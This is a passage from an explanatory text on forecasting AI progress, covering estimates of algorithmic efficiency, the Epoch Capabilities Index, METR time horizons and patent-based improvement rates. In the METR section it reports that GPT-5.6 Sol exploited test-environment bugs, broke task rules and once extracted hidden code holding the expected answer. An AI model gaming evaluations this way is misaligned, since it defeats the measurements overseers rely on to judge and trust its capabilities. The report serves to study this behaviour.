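A shift in spending toward chips with better price-performance could also mask a price rise. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At the end of 2025, moving a tenth of all chip spending from GB300s to TPU v6es would have raised average price-performance by 15%, even if no prices had changed. Forecasters should therefore track the prices of a few specific chips alongside the average.

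## Forecasting algorithmic efficiency

Better chips make each calculation cheaper, while better algorithms reduce the number of calculations a developer needs. To measure the saving from algorithms, researchers hold the result fixed and see how quickly the computation that reaches it falls. If a given test score takes F₀ FLOP of training at first and only F₁ FLOP t years later, then

k = ln(F₀/F₁) / t

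For example, a fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP over two years gives k = 2.30/2 = 1.15, or a 3.2-fold fall each year.

Published estimates of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year. Researchers hold different results fixed, compare different models, and disagree about what counts as an algorithm.

### The first estimates

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace gathered records from fields such as computer chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much progress as better hardware.

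Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 openly available image recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months (k = 0.52). Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this kind of result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but it may never reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated that efficiency in computer vision grew 2.5-fold a year (k = 0.92), with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6.0. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses this estimate.

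For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The study replaced N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, which both grow exponentially as methods improve. Training computation is roughly 6·N·D, so the efficiency rate is the sum of those two growth rates. For models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a fixed loss halved every eight months (k = 1.04), a 2.8-fold fall each year that most later writers round to threefold.

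The estimate is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold based on updated data. Ho also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 model assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers with the most computation may also have the best methods, which would make it hard for a regression to separate the effects of the two. Whitfill argued that this bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

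### Estimating efficiency from a capability scale

Individual tests rarely last long enough to show a trend, because models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used a single capability scale that combines results from 38 tests. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation F:

capability = s · ln F + b

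The slope s shows how much capability extra computation buys, and b shows how good the methods are. (The paper writes the slope as k, which in forecasting would be easy to confuse with the improvement rate.) Solving for F gives

F = e^((capability − b)/s)

If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for any fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/s). The improvement rate is therefore k = Δb/s. Estimating it takes four steps:

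1. Find a family of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. Their methods are the same, so the slope of capability against ln F gives s.
2. For every model with a known F, calculate b = capability − s·ln F.
3. Take the models that set a capability record when they came out, and fit a line to their b over time. Its slope is Δb.
4. Divide Δb by s.

Suppose two models in one family used 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 1.20 and 1.60 on the capability scale. Then s = 0.40/2.30 = 0.174. Suppose also that the world's best model scored 1.80 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later a new record-holder scored 2.80 with 10²⁶ FLOP. The tenfold increase in computation accounts for 0.40 of the gain, and better methods account for the other 0.60, so Δb is 0.30 a year. Then k = 0.30/0.174 = 1.73, which means the computation needed to reach a given score falls 5.6-fold each year. At the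 end of the two years, a developer could match the older record with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among record-setting models. This gives k = 1.77, which means the computation required falls about sixfold each year.

They also followed the models with the highest b to date, which they call the frontier of algorithmic quality. A small, well-designed model can set a record for b without being among the most capable. On this measure the central estimate is ninefold a year. Both results depend on which family provides the slope (95% intervals in brackets):

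| Family | Slope s | Yearly fall, record capability | Yearly fall, record algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) | 8-fold (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) | 4-fold (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) | 30-fold (20–40) |

The estimate is sensitive to the slope s because s enters the calculation twice. A lower s attributes more of the gain in capability to better methods, and it also makes the divisor smaller. In the worked example, lowering s from 0.174 to 0.12 raises the estimate from 5.6-fold to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it.

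Their alternative methods don't settle the matter. When they estimated s from all models with known computation, it rose to 0.22, and the yearly fall for record-setting models dropped to 2.7-fold. That 2.7-fold figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so the slope s partly reflects the better methods. A regression of capability on computation and release date gave a yearly fall of about 20-fold, but it has much the same difficulty separating the effects of computation and methods.

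### Gains that grow with scale

Keeping s fixed implies that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this by training small language models themselves. (Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*, the study of test prices.)

One set of ablation experiments changed one component of a model at a time and measured how much computation the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The components included the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the way a model keeps track of word order. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from a change of network design, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together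 produced only a 7.9-fold reduction. A forecaster who multiplies the savings reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two network designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM (long short-term memory) was a leading design for language before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a model refer directly to earlier tokens. For each design, they fitted the part of the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9:

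L − 1.9 = A · F^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with F FLOP, a Transformer needs computation proportional to F^(0.067/0.093), or F^0.72. The ratio of LSTM to Transformer computation is thus proportional to F^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time F rises tenfold. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM at a modest loss target and 29 times less at a stricter one.

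Most later refinements, by contrast, save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. The evidence is that a Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's.

Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a total saving of 3,360-fold compared with the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352. Because savings multiply, the paper measures shares in logarithms, so this change accounts for ln(352)/ln(3,360) = 72% of the total.

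Another factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most extra computation on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after their model. Correcting the old advice saved more computation at larger scales, where it had wasted more. The two changes make up 88% of the total, although the paper has to assume that developers followed the published advice.

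For small training runs, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a saving of less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the saving may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would give over a decade.

### Why a single yearly rate can mislead

If savings grow with scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new inventions. For example, developers could keep using the same Transformer but train it with more computation each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would then rise every year, even though it would be no more efficient than the previous year's Transformer.

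Gundlach and colleagues calculate this for mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. They stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

A forecaster can allow for this by splitting the rate in two:

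k(algorithms) = k₀ + c · k(computation)

where k₀ comes from new methods and c shows how strongly the savings depend on scale. In the LSTM comparison, k₀ is zero and k(algorithms) is ln(1.63) = 0.49. The paper has training computation growing 4.1-fold a year, a rate of 1.41, so c is about 0.35. If growth in computation halved, measured efficiency would grow at only 0.24, or 28% a year. Adding independent rates for spending, hardware and algorithms would miss this effect and make a forecast for a slowdown in spending too optimistic.

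The evidence for a large c is very uncertain. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends results from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the lines anchored at a measured point. The scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. The researchers also tuned the LSTM less thoroughly than the field has tuned Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

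Ho also notes in the Epoch AI essay that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that forecasts based on past algorithmic progress are invalid. Forecasters can reasonably use the ordinary rate when computation is likely to keep growing as before, and lower it when the forecast assumes a slowdown.

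### Catching up and moving ahead

A government that wants to know when a dangerous capability will spread to smaller developers needs to know the rate of catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to reproduce a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leading developers go beyond existing capabilities.

Catch-up is probably faster because followers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train their models on the leader's outputs. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the catch-up rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. He set score thresholds on an index that averages ten tests. For each threshold, he found the models that reached it with less training computation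 than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their computation over time.

The fall at the median threshold was 16-fold a year (k = 2.8). An average weighted towards the thresholds Scher trusted most was 57-fold a year (k = 4.1), which is the source of the "60×" in the title. His overall judgement was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line started with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computation, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and a large Llama model had too much influence on the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so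 the median is the safer figure.

Errors in the computation estimates are a more serious problem, because the method selects the model with the lowest estimate. If Epoch AI's database understates a model's computation, that model is likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis produced rates around 200-fold, partly because of two such errors.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, reached 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. That interval is wide enough to include a threefold reduction over the year. Scoring the forecast requires the same version of the index, whose tests Scher expected to change.

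Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measure catch-up differently in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, so the number of parameters needed for a fixed performance fell about 11-fold a year (k = 2.4).

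This rate is useful for predicting when a given capability will fit on a laptop or phone. It can't replace a rate for training computation, because developers can make up for a smaller model by training it longer. Cutting a model's parameters to a tenth and training it on ten times the data reduces the computation per token in use to about a tenth, but leaves its training computation, 6·N·D, unchanged.

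### What else the estimates include

Most of these studies attribute to algorithms any improvement that training computation does not explain. Better data accounts for a large part of that improvement. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because developers have replaced raw web pages with text that they filter heavily or generate for particular tasks.

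In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much better data and better training recipes each improved efficiency. They trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year (k = 0.45), or 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

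The 1.57-fold rate is probably too low for leading developers. Patel and Han used only public methods and small models, and they note that many improvements stabilize very large training runs rather than save computation in small ones. Data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both poor and good text. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same web crawl, so the gains from better selection are finite. Synthetic (model-generated) data could extend them, but the experiment did not test this.

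In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. This apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, and a company without access to a suitable teacher could not repeat it. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimate only from sixfold to about fivefold, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

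Post-training is further training after a model has learned to predict text, including the training that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training computation. Public records mostly omit the computation used for post-training, so if developers shift more of their budget to post-training, the added spending can look like improved efficiency.

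Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer. Part of the computation had moved from training to use. To separate this shift from gains in efficiency, a study would have to fix the number of tokens per answer, or add the computation used for a stated number of answers to the training computation.

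Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from tests that AI companies report with estimates from other tests. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. At s = 0.168, a difference of that size would match the effect of doubling computation.

### Which rate to use

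The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of 3- to 4-fold a year and argues that their agreement should not be reassuring, because they describe different things. For example, the 2024 language-model study concerns training, while the threefold rate in *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models. The post attributes most of that threefold gain to distillation.

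| What the estimate measures | Source | Period | Yearly gain | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation to match AlexNet | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.52 |
| Training computation for a fixed loss | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.04 |
| Savings from known methods, extrapolated to large models | Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.74 |
| Savings from public recipes and data in small models | Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 0.45 |
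| Training computation for a fixed capability, record-setting models | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | From 2023 | 6-fold | 1.8 |
| The same, models with the best algorithmic quality | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | From 2023 | 9-fold | 2.2 |
| Training computation to catch up | Scher | 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold | 2.8–4.1 |
| Parameters for a fixed performance | Xiao and colleagues | From 2023 | 11-fold | 2.4 |

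The estimates that include post-training are mostly higher than those limited to pre-training, and they cover later years. The table therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or whether researchers have started counting more kinds of it.

The predicted time, in years, for a company with a tenth of the leader's computation to be able to match today's best model is ln(10), or 2.3, divided by the natural log of the yearly catch-up factor. This gives 10 months at 16-fold a year and 7 months at 57-fold. The sixfold rate for record-setting models would give 16 months.

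Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, was improving 10-fold a year for the capabilities of the leading developers, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He has doubts about this figure because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet 10-fold a year would mean that methods had become nearly a million times as efficient in that time. Better data and savings that grow with scale may help explain so large a gain, but Ho is not sure they are enough.

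Algorithmic efficiency gains of 10-fold a year would multiply effective compute by 1,000 over three years, while gains of threefold a year would multiply it by 27. The available data don't rule out either rate, so a forecast for the frontier should include both. A forecast that assumes growth in training computation will slow should give more weight to the lower rate.

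## Extrapolating capability scores and task length

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so forecasting what models will be able to do also requires a measure of capability. Test scores are the obvious choice, but they cannot exceed 100%, and AI models now reach the top of new tests very quickly.

### Why a single test makes a poor series

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the problem set with a corrected one with 43 Tier 4 problems.

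A straight line through the two scores rises 6.6 percentage points a month, so it passes 100% almost immediately. Converting scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), removes the ceiling but makes the trend sensitive to single problems. With 43 problems, going from 41 to 42 correct answers adds 0.72 to the log-odds, and answering all 43 correctly makes them infinite.

A test that is too hard is no more useful. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but Ho and colleagues point out that both would score 0% on FrontierMath. The trend on one test also doesn't carry over to another. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition by two years, but could not have used it to predict that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

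### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around these limits by combining tests of different difficulty. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, which also produced one of the estimates of algorithmic efficiency in the previous section. The method assumes that

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The paper estimated every C, D and α together from 1,324 scores of 179 models.

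Two tests can be put on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose α is 1 for both tests, and a model scores 88% on an old test and 27% on a new one. Those scores have log-odds of 2 and −1, so the new test is 3 units harder. If a later model scores 73% on the new test (log-odds of 1), it is 2 units more capable than the first model. We can then predict, without running the old test, that the later model should score 98% on it (log-odds of 4).

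The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65 on the paper's scale, while Epoch's index puts them at 125.8 and 150, so one unit is about 23 index points. On a test with α = 1, one more index point raises the score of a model near 50% by about one percentage point. Only differences between index values are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 20% better than a model at 125.

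The scale is already a kind of logarithm, so steady progress makes a straight line on ordinary axes. Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. At these rates, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 20 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen a little faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

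A single score doesn't show which kinds of task a model does better or worse on. For example, Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' fit predicted on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified, and worse on a test that uses images. The index still needs new tests that current models fail, but the difficulty of those tests is hard to estimate because most models score close to zero on them.

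### Measuring tasks in human time

People can understand the unit of METR's time horizon without knowing the tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the three steps of the measurement.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
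2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve for the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

The fit gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the steepness of the curve. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons have similar growth rates, but they come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% trend does not independently confirm the 50% trend. Horizons at much higher thresholds cannot be measured yet. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length.

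A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies between tasks near a model's horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

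### How the start date sets the forecast

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 320 minutes, starting from the model's release in late November 2025. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

| Data since | Doubling time | k | After one year | After two years | Reaches 167 hours |
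|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 1.29 | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.93 | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.86 | 93 hours | 1,610 hours | February 2027 |

The fastest forecast is 4.8 times the slowest after one year and 23 times after two. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the starting point is about as uncertain as the one-year forecast. For a forecast of a few months, measuring the current level well therefore matters more than choosing the right start date.

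The 89-day figure has the weakest support. It is based on only two years of data, and METR gave no interval for it, while the interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. It also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had just expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and on the old suite the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

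The 197-day figure is based on the longest record, but much of that record predates reasoning models. It makes sense for a forecast many years ahead if fast and slow periods are likely to average out. The case for 89 days depends on the recent speed-up lasting. If much of the speed-up came from developers moving computation into a new kind of training, it should fade once that training uses a large share of the available computation.

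In January 2026, the 131-day rate was a reasonable central choice for a forecast one or two years ahead, with the other two rates as slow and fast cases. A forecaster who publishes only one line should at least state its start date and the reason for choosing that date. Another option is to give percentiles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within two months, she thought even that was too low.

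### Where measurement stands

The strongest models now succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depend increasingly on how METR analyses the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve too flat and so raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction had little effect on the long-run trend. Poleg, who charts a later version of METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

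Time horizon estimates for individual models can be uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the central estimate from 12 hours to about 7. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. The better scores gave a shorter horizon because the fitted curve could be steeper without a few failures on easy tasks flattening it.

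The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it judges that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. The original suite also had few tasks in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025.

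METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure longer horizons. A forecaster should treat this result as a lower bound when fitting the trend, because entering it as exactly 16 hours would make the trend too shallow.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June. Some of its attempts exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, and METR (2026) detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

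| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these values robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

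On 20 November 2026, METR released results from an expanded task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

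Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. The three doubling times from January give horizons of 15, 24 and 49 hours for its release date. If a work week means 40 hours, the fastest rate came closest, although the new suite is not directly comparable with the old one. Starting from 40 hours, a 110-day doubling time gives about 400 hours a year later. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 280 hours, one of 89 days gives about 700, and the rate since 2019 gives 145.

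### The dispute over the curve's shape

All these forecasts assume the doubling time stays constant. METR defends this assumption on the grounds that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

The case for growth faster than exponential is partly conceptual. An AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR researchers think this is a good reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but they have little data on how much. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, changing the parameter that controls this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder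 from 2028 to 2050.

A different definition of the horizon can produce the same kind of explosion today. Human professionals also fail long tasks, so *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate drops below theirs. The figure in the title comes from METR's existing human results. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 36 minutes. The estimated date of human-level performance changes much less, from early to late 2026.

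There is also evidence that the scores are rising faster than before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The result depends on including unreleased models. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. A jump raises every later forecast by the same factor, while a faster rate raises them by a factor that grows each year.

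Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier.

Ge and colleagues instead fit sigmoid curves. METR's November results are among the first that could distinguish their two-part curve from an exponential. A doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but the change of task suite weakens that evidence.

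Small changes in the doubling time take a long while to show up. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days, and each one after that takes 10% less time, the same time, or 10% more. The horizon then grows by these factors:

| Each doubling takes | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.6 | 213 | 146,000 |
| The same time | 6.9 | 48 | 328 |
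| 10% more time than the last | 6.0 | 25 | 83 |

In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 years. After one year, however, all three results are within a factor of 1.5, a difference smaller than METR's usual measurement error. Telling the curves apart would take about two more years of data, or much better measurements. The most useful data would come from running old and new models on the same suite, with more tasks of 40 hours or longer that people have completed.

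### Tidy tests and real work

Critics also question whether the trend holds outside the tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real jobs. All of them can be scored automatically, none involve working with other agents, few limit resources as real projects do, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that the people who supplied the human completion times were few and unrepresentative.

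METR concedes much of this criticism. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, and it found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Its estimates of how long tasks take people fit a newly hired worker better than someone who already knows the project. Horizons also vary between fields, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR replies that the trends in other fields are also exponential, and that it meant to measure the rate of improvement, for which the exact length of the horizon matters less.

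The November update tried to include some of what the earlier tasks left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If horizons on real work are shorter than on the tests by a constant factor, METR's reply holds, and the forecast only needs to be delayed. Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points, he infers horizons from ECI scores that are 33 and 41 times as long. That gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the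 tests also give the wrong growth rate for real work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough check that applies METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. It doubled every five months, only somewhat slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes because the fitted curve became flatter.

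Two ranges of task length are too few for a reliable curve, and the 80% values lie well outside them. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Still, the calculation shows that the choice of threshold can matter more for real work than it does on METR's tests. Forecasts of when AI will do work that nobody has time to check should use the 80% horizon or a stricter one, fitted to records of that work where they exist.

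## Estimating a rate from patents when there is no performance record

Fitting a rate requires repeated measurements of performance over many years, and most technologies don't have them. In MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, engineer Anuraag Singh says researchers have rarely, if ever, made such measurements in software and clinical medicine. Christopher Magee's group at MIT had collected performance records for 30 technology domains, but those domains account for less than 15% of US patents.

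Nearly every technology has patents, and each patent has a date, official codes for the type of invention, and a list of earlier patents it cites. Magee's group proposed that the pattern of these citations indicates how quickly a technology improves. If so, a forecaster can estimate k without measuring performance.

### From citation counts to centrality

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared ten patent measures with the observed improvement rates (k) of 28 domains. The rates ranged from 0.03 for electric motors to 0.65 for optical communication.

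| Patent measure, averaged or totalled over a domain | Correlation with k |
|---|---|
| Citations received within three years of publication | 0.76 |
| Publication date of the patents it cites | 0.72 |
| Age of the patents it cites | −0.59 |
| Publication year | 0.54 |
| All citations received | 0.48 |
| Share of citations received that come within three years | 0.39 |
| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | 0.38 |
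| Number of patents | 0.33 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 |
| Share of citations that go to other domains | 0.11 |

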